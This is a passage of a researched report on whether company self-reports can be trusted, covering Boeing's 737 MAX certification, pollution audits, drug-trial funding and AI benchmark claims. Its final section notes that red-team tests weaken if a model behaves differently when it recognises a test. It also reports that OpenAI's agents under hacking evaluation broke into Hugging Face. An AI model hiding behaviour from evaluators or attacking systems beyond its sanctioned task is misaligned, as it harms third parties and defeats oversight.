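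Much of the rest looks like honest error. Boeing's engineers treated MCAS as a small addition to a proven aircraft and did not think hard enough about how it would interact with everything else. The committee found that the MAX's chief engineer had approved the software without fully understanding it. Boeing had made a similar mistake with the 787, whose lithium batteries caught fire. According to the NTSB, Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire, and the FAA's reviewers did not notice the omission.

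The FAA's oversight was weak even where it had the information. Its flight-test staff knew about the redesign but did not tell the other offices. The FAA also let Boeing leave out a modern system for displaying and ranking alerts, after Boeing argued that the cost was out of proportion to the safety benefit. Every other Boeing airliner then in production had such a system. In two other cases, one on the MAX and one on the 787, FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing.

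The FAA might not have stopped MCAS even if Boeing had told it everything. The committee thought that FAA specialists who knew the details would probably have recognised that MCAS could overpower the pilots' controls. But the FAA got a full picture in January 2019, after the first crash, when it reviewed MCAS in detail for the first time. Its draft report found that Boeing had complied with the rules, and the MAX kept flying until the second crash. In December 2018, the FAA had estimated internally that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it judged that warning pilots would be enough until Boeing corrected the software.

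The investigators disagree on several points:

- In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, published in 2021, the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The House committee agreed that the aircraft might have complied with the rules, and took this as proof that the rules were inadequate. Prosecutors, by contrast, charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the FAA.
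- The FAA certified the MAX as a variant of the 1967 aircraft, which exempted it from some newer requirements. A committee that the Transportation Secretary appointed asked experts whether treating it as a new type would have made it safer, and they all said no. The House committee thought a full review might have exposed the problem, and a Boeing engineer who worked on the MAX called the experts' conclusion "utterly incorrect".
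- Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, the badly calibrated sensor, the missing log entry and the crew's handling of the emergency. The House committee gave less weight to maintenance and pilots. American and French investigators later complained that Ethiopia's final report had paid too little attention to its crew.
- After the crashes, according to HSToday, the inspector general found the FAA's response consistent with its usual process for assessing risk. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was recertifying the MAX, and that senior FAA officials might have obstructed the inspector general's review.

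The simulator tests concerned pilots' reaction times, which Boeing had misjudged the first time. If the Senate staff were right, Boeing was still trying to influence the evidence on reaction times after 346 people had died.

### How often certified airliners prove unsafe

Like any scandal, the MAX cannot give a rate without a count of the aircraft that came through the same system without trouble.

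Flying is extremely safe. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death, in a period with more than 10 million commercial flights a year. By then, manufacturers' employees had been approving parts of designs for decades, and aviation authorities around the world delegate work much as the FAA does. This record would be hard to explain if manufacturers routinely lied about safety on a large scale.

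But certification is only part of the reason flying is safe. Pilots are well trained, airlines inspect their aircraft, and investigators examine each crash so that manufacturers can fix the cause. Every large aviation authority also delegates certification work, so there is no comparison group to show what the safety record would be without delegation. By common estimates, the MAX had made about half a million flights before the FAA grounded it, and two of them ended in fatal crashes, a rate of about four per million flights. The industry's worldwide rate in 2018 was about one major jet accident per five million flights, so the MAX's rate was roughly 20 times as high. A rate based on two crashes is very uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

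Groundings give a rough rate of suspected design faults in whole aircraft. American companies have put about 13 families of large jet airliner into service since the 1950s, counting all versions of a family as one. The FAA has grounded aircraft from three of them over a suspected design fault: the DC-10 in 1979, the 787 in 2013 and the 737 MAX in 2019. That is 23%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 54%. The DC-10 is a doubtful case because bad maintenance had damaged the aircraft whose crash led to the grounding, and leaving it out reduces the rate to 15%. Counting each version separately would lower the rate to perhaps one in ten, since the 737 alone has had 13.

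Groundings are an imperfect measure of unsafe designs. The 787 was grounded over battery fires that killed nobody, while the DC-10 was not grounded after a badly designed cargo door caused a crash that killed 346 people near Paris in 1974. A grounding also doesn't mean that the manufacturer misled anyone. Of the three cases, investigators found substantial concealment only in that of the MAX.

Both recent groundings involved aircraft that Boeing developed under the 2005 programme. The House committee considered weak oversight under that programme a contributing cause of both groundings, though it accepted that the programme could not explain every problem. Two cases are too few to show that the programme made certification worse.

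Boeing made a very large number of statements to the FAA about the MAX, and presumably nearly all of them were true, so by that measure its reports were reliable. But somewhere between one in ten and one in four American airliner designs had a problem serious enough to ground them after both the manufacturer and the regulator had declared them safe. This second rate matters more to passengers, because one false assumption can be enough to bring an aircraft down. For the same reason, the share of accurate sentences in a safety report is a poor measure of whether the product is safe.

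### The case for delegation, and the reply

The argument for delegation is mainly practical. Manufacturers employ the people who know the aircraft best, and the FAA could not easily hire enough of them. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Delegation also lets FAA engineers concentrate on the riskiest items. Company staff sometimes act against the company's short-term interest. In May 2017, less than a week before the first MAX delivery, Boeing suspended MAX flights because an engine supplier might have provided defective parts.

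Critics reply that the arrangement works only if the FAA knows which items are risky, and the FAA often has to learn this from the manufacturer. Boeing did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, and if it had, the FAA would probably have examined the system more closely. So the FAA relied on Boeing's account both for evidence about each item and for deciding which items to check. This is a serious weakness in any system that sends scarce inspectors where the risk seems highest.

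The obvious remedy is to choose some checks without relying on the company's classification. In 2017 the unions representing FAA engineers made a related criticism of a plan to move staff from early work on designs to audits after approval. They warned that late audits were unlikely to find unsafe features and would leave many aircraft needing expensive repairs. The unions had jobs at stake, but their prediction fairly described what happened to the MAX. The inspector general had already found in 2015 that the FAA's oversight tended to turn up minor problems such as paperwork errors.

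The threat of losing their authority is also a weak deterrent for bad representatives. The FAA rarely withdraws it, and in one case took more than three years to decide not to renew an engineer whose work had worried the agency. Representatives who keep quiet about a concern are even harder to discipline, because no rule required Boeing's staff to pass such concerns on.

### What has changed since the crashes

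Congress addressed several of these weaknesses in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate the approval of critical new features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them, including how pilots are expected to react. The agency must also approve each representative and assign them FAA advisers. The act made it illegal for company managers to interfere with representatives' work.

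The law would have covered most of what went wrong with MCAS. It is less clear whether it has changed behaviour. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had improved its delegated unit, but that managers could still retaliate against representatives, for instance through their pay.

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that four bolts were missing and blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and supervision in its factory. It also criticised the FAA's oversight. In the audit that followed, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks on its production of the MAX, according to the New York Times. The blowout resulted from a manufacturing fault, not a design failure, but it shows that the safety of a certified design also depends on the company's records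 of how it built each aircraft. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the same factory, had warned Boeing in 2018 that production pressure was endangering quality. The House committee found no evidence that the problems he reported had contributed to the two crashes.

The criminal case ended without a conviction. Under the 2021 agreement Boeing accepted $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation, and prosecutors agreed to drop the fraud charge after three years if it reformed. A jury acquitted Forkner in 2022. In 2024 prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the government agreed to drop the prosecution under a new deal worth about $1.1 billion. The judge dismissed the case that November, though he said he did not think this served the public interest. Volkswagen pleaded guilty and was convicted, but it had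 used software to cheat a test, whereas Boeing had left regulators with an outdated description.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of violations. The FAA said that in one, a Boeing employee had pressed a company representative to sign off a 737 MAX that the representative had found did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Two weeks later the FAA gave Boeing back some of the authority it had taken away after the crashes, allowing company representatives to issue the final safety certificates for some individual 737 MAXs and 787s. Boeing and the FAA issue them in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch production.

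## Controlled experiments on who pays the checker and how readers discount

Boeing paid the people who approved parts of its designs for the FAA, but we can't tell from the 737 MAX how much that mattered, because every large aircraft maker pays its representatives the same way. Drug trials have different funders, but companies choose which trials to fund, and those trials may differ from others in more than their funding. A cleaner test would choose at random who pays the checker. Nobody seems to have run one for drugs, aircraft or cars, but economists have run one on factory pollution in India, where the checks were simple enough for someone else to repeat.

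### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for factories likely to pollute heavily. Each factory chose its auditor from a pool of certified firms and paid the fee. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent the results to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

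Audit prices were a sign that the safeguards weren't working. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, but a proper set of measurements cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common type. Some auditors were presumably reporting measurements they had never taken.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator from 2009. A lottery put 233 of the 473 factories, all around Ahmedabad and Surat, under a new auditing system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, typically about ten days later, to repeat a random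 fifth of the readings. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table gives the results.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
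| All pollutants: readings within the limit when repeated | 56% | 62% |
| Excess passes (percentage points) | 29 | 5 |
| Chimney particles: auditors' readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Chimney particles: repeated readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell in that range, while 59% of the repeated readings were over the limit. The repeated readings also included more very low values, so auditors had overstated the pollution of some clean factories. Auditors who were adjusting real measurements in the client's favour would be unlikely to do that, which suggests that many wrote down a plausible number instead.

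These figures give a rough likelihood ratio for a pass, which is how many times as likely a reading truly within the limit was to pass as one over it. Under the old system, 44% of readings were truly over the limit, and auditors passed about two-thirds of those. If they also passed every reading within the limit, the ratio was only about 1.5. Under the new system, they passed about one in seven of the readings over the limit, which raises the ratio to about 7 on the same assumption. Both ratios are upper bounds, because auditors must sometimes have failed a reading that was within the limit.

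Some of the 29-point excess may have come from the factories rather than the auditors, because factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls harder that day, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory. But factories under the new system had the same notice, and the excess there was only 5 points, so advance notice probably explains little. The 29-point figure may also not exactly represent all old-system factories, because the researchers chose which ones to re-measure partly to cover auditors who were working under both systems.

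In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, which allowed the researchers to check whether the new system had merely attracted more honest firms. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the central pool was paying them. So the false reports depended heavily on the terms of the job, and a regulator might have achieved little by looking for more honest auditors.

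### What the factories did about it

More truthful audits also reduced pollution. An independent survey about six months after the last audits found that pollutant concentrations were 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The 0.21 estimate depends heavily on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine because those factories had long records of violations.

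The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The factories that cleaned up were the worst polluters, which were also the ones the regulator punished most severely. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reporting seems to have changed behaviour only where a bad report had serious consequences.

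### How far the Gujarat result carries over

The researchers changed four things at once, so the experiment can't show that payment alone made the difference. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because a higher fee without re-measurement would just be extra income for the auditor, and re-measurement without random assignment would leave lenient auditors in demand. There is some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but the bonus wasn't randomly assigned, so something else could have changed at the same time.

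The 29 points are a poor guide to other industries. Gujarat's auditors were selling reports for less than the cost of the work, and the regulator had largely stopped using them. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors may behave better in markets with a few large firms, which have more reputation to lose, but add that American financial history shows reputation isn't enough by itself. They cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the one paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

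The effect should run in the same direction for Europe's car-testing firms and outside evaluators of AI models, because they also depend on the companies they check, but its size is less likely to carry over. The remedy is harder to copy because the checks are harder to repeat. An engineering college can repeat a chimney reading in a day with the same method and compare it with a legal limit. A regulator would find it much harder to repeat a drug trial, and AI evaluators have few agreed measurements to repeat.

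The new system cost about $1,300 more per factory, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the benefits at $7,300. They studied the system for only two years, and the colleges might have begun colluding with the auditors if it had lasted longer.

### Doctors and the funding label

When regulators can't change who pays, readers can still take the payment into account. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) tested whether doctors do. In the study, 269 American specialists in internal medicine read summaries of invented trials of three drugs, one for high cholesterol, one for diabetes and one for angina. The researchers varied each trial's rigour across three levels by changing features such as blinding, the number of patients, dropout and length of follow-up. They also varied whether the summary listed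 the funder as a large drug company, listed it as the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency) or didn't mention one.

The odds that the doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about three times as high after a high-rigour trial as after a medium-rigour one. The odds were about a third lower when the summary named a company as the funder than when it named no funder, and about half those for an identical trial with NIH funding. The doctors also had less confidence in the results of company-funded trials and rated their methods as less rigorous, although the methods were the same.

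Kesselheim said the discount was about the same size for rigorous trials as for weak ones (Medical Xpress, 2012). This worried the researchers, who thought doctors' trust in a trial should depend mainly on its methods, according to a summary by the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard. The doctors did take rigour into account, however. If the effects of rigour and funding simply combine, the odds for a rigorous company-funded trial were still about twice those for a medium-quality trial with no named funder.

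Hostility to industry probably doesn't explain the discount, since 76% of the doctors had themselves received industry support (Splete, 2012). A bigger worry is that they knew the trials were invented and the study was about funding, as *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a doctor's post for NEJM, points out. Someone who knows that researchers are watching for scepticism about drug companies may well show more of it than usual.

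Later experiments found much smaller effects. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (2014), French general practitioners who did not know the study's aim read summaries of real company-funded trials. Naming the funder made no significant difference to their confidence. When the summaries also listed the authors' financial ties, the doctors rated the treatment's benefit 0.8 points lower, which was close to statistical significance. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Dutch psychiatrists gave trials almost the same credibility score with a company funder as without one (4.64 against 4.76). They found unfavourable results more credible than favourable ones (5.10 against 4.29), so they may have discounted favourable results regardless of who funded the trial.

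These experiments suggest that doctors can discount for funding when someone points it out, but mostly don't otherwise. Ordinary reading is probably closer to the French and Dutch experiments, because journals usually put funding details near the end of an article, as Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?* notes. A 2005 essay, *Medical Journals Are an Extension of the Marketing Arm of Pharmaceutical Companies*, argued that people are used to discounting advertisements but treat a randomised trial as among the best evidence there is, even if a company paid for it.

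### Whether the doctors' discount was justified

Kesselheim's study appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). Jeffrey Drazen, the journal's editor at the time, wrote that doctors should judge a trial by the quality of the information in the full report. The post for NEJM replied that many of the choices that favour a company, such as testing its drug against a weak rival, don't show up in a summary or even in an eight-page article.

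Cochrane found that the standard quality checks miss the industry bias, which mostly supports that reply. If how rigorous a trial looks doesn't reveal the bias, it makes sense to discount a rigorous-looking company trial about as much as a weak one.

A made-up example gives a rough idea of whether the size of the discount was reasonable. Suppose that half of new drugs work, and that independent trials are favourable for 80% of working drugs and 20% of the others. Half of all independent trials will then be favourable, and applying Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 raises this to about 64% for company trials. If the extra successes are spread evenly between the two groups, company trials are favourable for 94% of working drugs and 34% of the others. The likelihood ratio of a favourable result then falls about 30%, from 4 to about 2.8. If all the extra successes go to drugs that don't work, it falls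 nearly 60%, to about 1.7.

Kesselheim's doctors cut their odds of prescribing by between a third and a half, which is within that range. The match is loose, since a doctor's willingness to prescribe also depends on things like side effects and existing treatments. The example also treats Cochrane's whole gap as bias, but some of it comes from which drugs companies choose to test and which rivals they test them against. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, for example, 85% of trials with company funding and 67% of the others had a positive main result, again a ratio of 1.27. The 18-point gap narrowed to 14 points among trials against an active rival, and to 9 among trials against a placebo or no treatment. Neither smaller gap was statistically significant, though the groups may have been too small to detect a real difference.

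*How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, a post on the health-policy blog The Incidental Economist, says that a discount can be rational but that its right size is unclear. Oostrom's later work suggests that it depends on whether the trial was pre-registered. A discount of a third to a half was therefore about right for much of the literature these doctors knew, but is probably too large for a registered trial whose results match its plan.

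Readers can better judge how much to discount a result if they know what the funder did as well as who it was. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, knowing the funder's role helps them judge whether the comparison treatment was relevant and whether the article might report only favourable results. A company that supplied free pills and a company whose staff analysed the data are both funders, but the second had far more opportunity to influence the results.

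### When silence is bad news

A funding label can't help with a trial that the reader never sees. But in 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, companies would publish even their bad results. This would happen through a process called unravelling, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains step by step.

Suppose five companies each sell a drug, and the drugs cause a serious side effect in 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of patients. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it. If they all keep quiet, readers will assume the average, 3%, for every drug, so the companies with 1% and 2% gain by publishing. The remaining drugs average 4%, so the company with 3% gains by publishing too. The average of the silent drugs then rises to 4.5%, the company with 4% publishes, and readers can work out that the last drug is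 at 5% even if its maker stays silent.

If this worked in practice, regulators would hardly need to require disclosure. But Duke University's lecture slides *Disclosure models* (2025) list two strong assumptions behind the result, that publishing costs nothing and that readers know the company has the information. The company must also be unable to lie, so the argument doesn't apply to a firm like Volkswagen, which reported false results.

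For safety tests, the assumption that most often fails is that readers know the company has a result. Suppose, in the same example, that each company has only a 50% chance of having run the test, and that readers can't tell which ones did. A silent company may then have nothing to report. The companies with 1%, 2% and 3% still publish if they have a result, but those with 4% and 5% stay silent and blend in with the companies that ran no test. Readers estimate about 3.4% for a silent company's drug, which is lower than the worst company's true 5%. About two in seven silent companies are hiding a bad result.

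Silence hurts a company more when readers are surer that it ran the test. If each company has a 90% chance of having run it, the company with 4% does better by publishing, and only the one with 5% stays silent. Readers then estimate about 4.3% for a drug whose results are unpublished. A public list of the tests that companies have run would therefore put pressure on them to publish, even if nobody required them to release the results.

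The antidepressant record fits this, since all the registered trials of the newer drugs were published in journals and most of the unregistered ones were not.

The process can also stop when publishing would hurt a company, for example by giving away a trade secret. Duke University explains that a company with a middling result may then stay silent, so readers can't assume the worst of it. Drug makers made a similar objection to publishing the FDA's rejection letters. Honest companies can have a real reason to stay silent, and dishonest ones can use the same reason as an excuse.

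A company may also not know which result its audience would like, a case that CLS Blue Sky Blog considers. A test showing that an AI model is very good at finding flaws in software could attract customers but alarm regulators, so a developer might prefer to publish nothing about it.

Finally, readers have to notice that something is missing. If investors had assumed the worst about any reasons a company left out when the FDA rejected its drug, companies would have gained little by leaving them out. The companies in Lurie's study mostly kept quiet even about higher death rates, so they evidently expected investors not to assume the worst. Investors who knew only that the FDA had rejected a drug couldn't tell whether the letter mentioned deaths, a missing trial or a problem at the factory.

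## What outside checks of AI developers' reports have found

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files or of Gujarat's repeated chimney readings. Outsiders can check some of what developers claim, mainly their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that anyone with the tasks and the model can rerun. Safety claims are harder to check, so most available comparisons concern a model's capabilities. Capability results also matter for safety, because developers use them in part to decide which safeguards a model needs.

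### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model and reported its score on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days. o3 scored just over 25%, while models such as GPT-4 had managed less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, tested it independently. Epoch's result was about 10%, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025). By August OpenAI was giving a third figure, in *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025).

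| Date | Who ran the test | Version of o3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI | Preview | Just over 25% |
| April 2025 | Epoch AI | Released | About 10% |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Released, at high reasoning effort | 15.8% |

The gap between the first two figures is too large to be due to chance. If OpenAI used the 180 problems that existed in December, the 95% confidence interval for its score is about 19% to 31%. The interval for Epoch's score on its later set of 290 problems is about 7% to 14%.

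Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's tests, so it can only suggest why its own result for o3 was lower than OpenAI's 25%. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons, which are that OpenAI used better software around the model, that it used more computing power for each answer, and that the set of problems was different. According to Gülen (2025), *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10*, the 25% came from aggressive computing settings, and OpenAI had also published a lower bound that matched Epoch's result. Someone who read OpenAI's figures closely could have predicted roughly what Epoch found, though headlines reported the 25%.

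The released o3 was also a different model from the preview. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, had tested the preview in December at OpenAI's invitation. The preview scored 76%, or 88% with more computing power. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, and at high effort it often returned no answer. OpenAI confirmed that the model had changed and that the released version had less computing power available to it. It also said that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

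Outside evaluators verified the December ARC-AGI scores, but the scores were still a poor guide to the model that customers could buy four months later. Such a check is useful only if the evaluator tests the version that goes on sale, at the settings customers get. The December FrontierMath and ARC-AGI scores could have misled buyers even if both were accurate.

### Whether the funder had seen the questions

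OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark, but many people learned this only after the o3 demonstration. Epoch AI admits in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it did not communicate clearly enough about its relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned the 300 core problems and has most of the answers. A company with this access could train its model on the problems, on purpose or by accident.

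Epoch AI withholds some FrontierMath answers, and some of the hardest problems, from OpenAI to test whether access to them raises its models' scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems whose answers OpenAI had and 42% of those whose answers it lacked. On the hardest tier, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55% of those it had not. Neither difference was statistically significant. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro, also did better on the hardest problems that OpenAI had not seen.

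This is decent evidence that OpenAI did not train on the answers to inflate its scores. But only 53 of the 290 main problems have answers that OpenAI lacks, so the comparison would probably miss an advantage smaller than about 15 points.

Some of the gap between a developer's score and an outside evaluator's can come from the evaluator's mistakes or from its limit on how much text models can use. In November 2025 Epoch AI multiplied by ten the amount of text that models could read and write per FrontierMath problem, because more and more models were hitting the limit. In June 2026 it released a corrected version of the benchmark, fixing errors in 42% of the problems.

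### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize also tested Astra and got two scores, 99.9% and 62.7%, according to its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that sends the game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness uses tools the developer built for its own model, preserving the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensing the history when it grows too long. With those tools and its reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than it scored at maximum reasoning on the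 standard harness.

OpenAI had argued for the second harness before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the standard harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's. OpenAI says its settings are the ones it uses in its products, which is a fair reason to prefer them. ARC Prize also has a fair reason for keeping the standard harness, since companies can't be compared unless their models face the same conditions. It now publishes both scores.

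The comparison with the older model was more misleading than the score. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote says that Astra ran on OpenAI's harness, but the 7.8% came from the standard one, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still an enormous gain. The Next Web and many others had earlier reported the mismatched figures without the caveat. The footnote was accurate but, like the funding label on a drug trial, made little difference to what people took away.

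OpenAI investigated the test because the result was disappointing, and found a real problem. The company would have had less reason to investigate a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. An evaluator using only the standard harness would have missed about two-thirds of Sol's score on those games, and one with a poor harness could miss as much on a hacking test.

### Variants that companies tested in private

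In AI, the nearest thing to an unpublished drug trial may be a model variant that a company tests and then drops. On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The press and the industry closely follow the ranking these votes produce. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million of these contests and 243 models. It found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to releasing Llama 4.

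Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every score is honestly measured. Suppose a company enters 27 identical copies of one model, and each rating has a margin of error of 27 points either way, like one rating in the dispute. The best copy will score about 28 points above its true rating by luck alone. LMArena, which runs the site, puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The two figures are compatible because a rating based on more votes has a smaller margin of error. LMArena adds in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the effect fades as people keep voting after the release. It also says that the paper's simulated gains of over 100 points depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary.

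LMArena reasonably argues that a company that tests many versions and releases the best one has produced a better model, but this defence works only if people get the version with the high score. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that ranked second on the site was an experimental one tuned for conversation. When the site tested the version that Meta had released, it came 32nd. LMArena said in a statement quoted on the blog Birchtree that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. Of the capability cases here, this is the clearest mismatch between a promoted score and the product, although the second-ranked model did have "experimental" in its name.

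In reply to the paper, LMArena said it publishes scores only for models that companies release. The programmer Simon Willison objected that the public still can't see how many attempts a company needed. The same gap in drug research led medical journals to demand trial registration.

Singh and several colleagues work for Cohere, which competes on LMArena and had complained that its models appeared there too rarely. LMArena also has an interest in the dispute, since it would lose relevance without the big developers' models. The two sides mostly disagree about how large the effect was and whether the rules were fair, not about whether private testing took place. LMArena has promised that if a company tested more than ten variants at once, it will label the resulting score provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

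### Checking claims about safety

Researchers have studied what developers leave out of their safety reports more than whether the contents are true. In 2025 Anka Reuel and colleagues compared 186 release reports from developers with 183 later evaluations, looking at social effects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. The developers' reporting was thin and had declined in some areas. Outside evaluators covered bias and harmful content more fully, but they couldn't find out some things, such as where the training data came from.

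The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025. The 2025 edition used new criteria and covered some new companies, so companies may not have become that much more secretive. The index did not measure whether the published statements were accurate.

Safety claims are also hard to check because a good result often means that nothing happened. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a reader learns when a model complies with none of 520 harmful requests, the number in one widely used test set. The likelihood ratios below compare a safer model with one that misbehaves twice as often.

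| How often the less safe model misbehaves | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 |

A clean result is therefore good evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones. If an outside tester repeated the exercise with 520 new requests and also found nothing, the ratio in the third row would rise only to about 1.7. Reaching a ratio of 10 at that failure rate would take about 4,600 requests in total. So a developer and an outside evaluator can agree and still leave readers with little idea of whether a rare, catastrophic failure is possible.

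Kaur's calculation assumes that the requests are independent and that the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. If it does, as Volkswagen's cars did, the clean result is even weaker evidence of safety. Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of requests. If a tester could break an unsafe model nine times in ten and a safe one only once in ten, a single failed attempt would give a ratio of 9. Few outside evaluators can show that they are this good, because they would have to try their methods on models already known to be unsafe.

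Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for much of what they know. Brundage and colleagues say it is not yet feasible to do audits that can rule out serious deception by the company, though some new laws and plans to place evaluators inside the companies may help make such audits possible.

### What companies said after something went wrong

Incidents are easier to check, because someone outside the company often has a record of what happened. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried it out. In late August OpenAI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each published a report. The two reports agreed on the main point, that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

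OpenAI deserves some credit for this, but its report came after the victim's, so we can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would have gone public if nobody else had. METR could study the agents' reasoning only because OpenAI had kept it and was willing to share it.

The robotaxi company Cruise, then owned mainly by General Motors, behaved much worse. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about six metres.

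Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company left it out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Regulators learned what happened from the car's video. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. It found that staff had meant to play the video in meetings with officials rather than describe it, but that a bad internet connection had probably stopped some officials from seeing it clearly. That may explain what happened in the meetings, but not the written reports. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal safety agency $1.5 million. It also admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report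 to influence an investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine.

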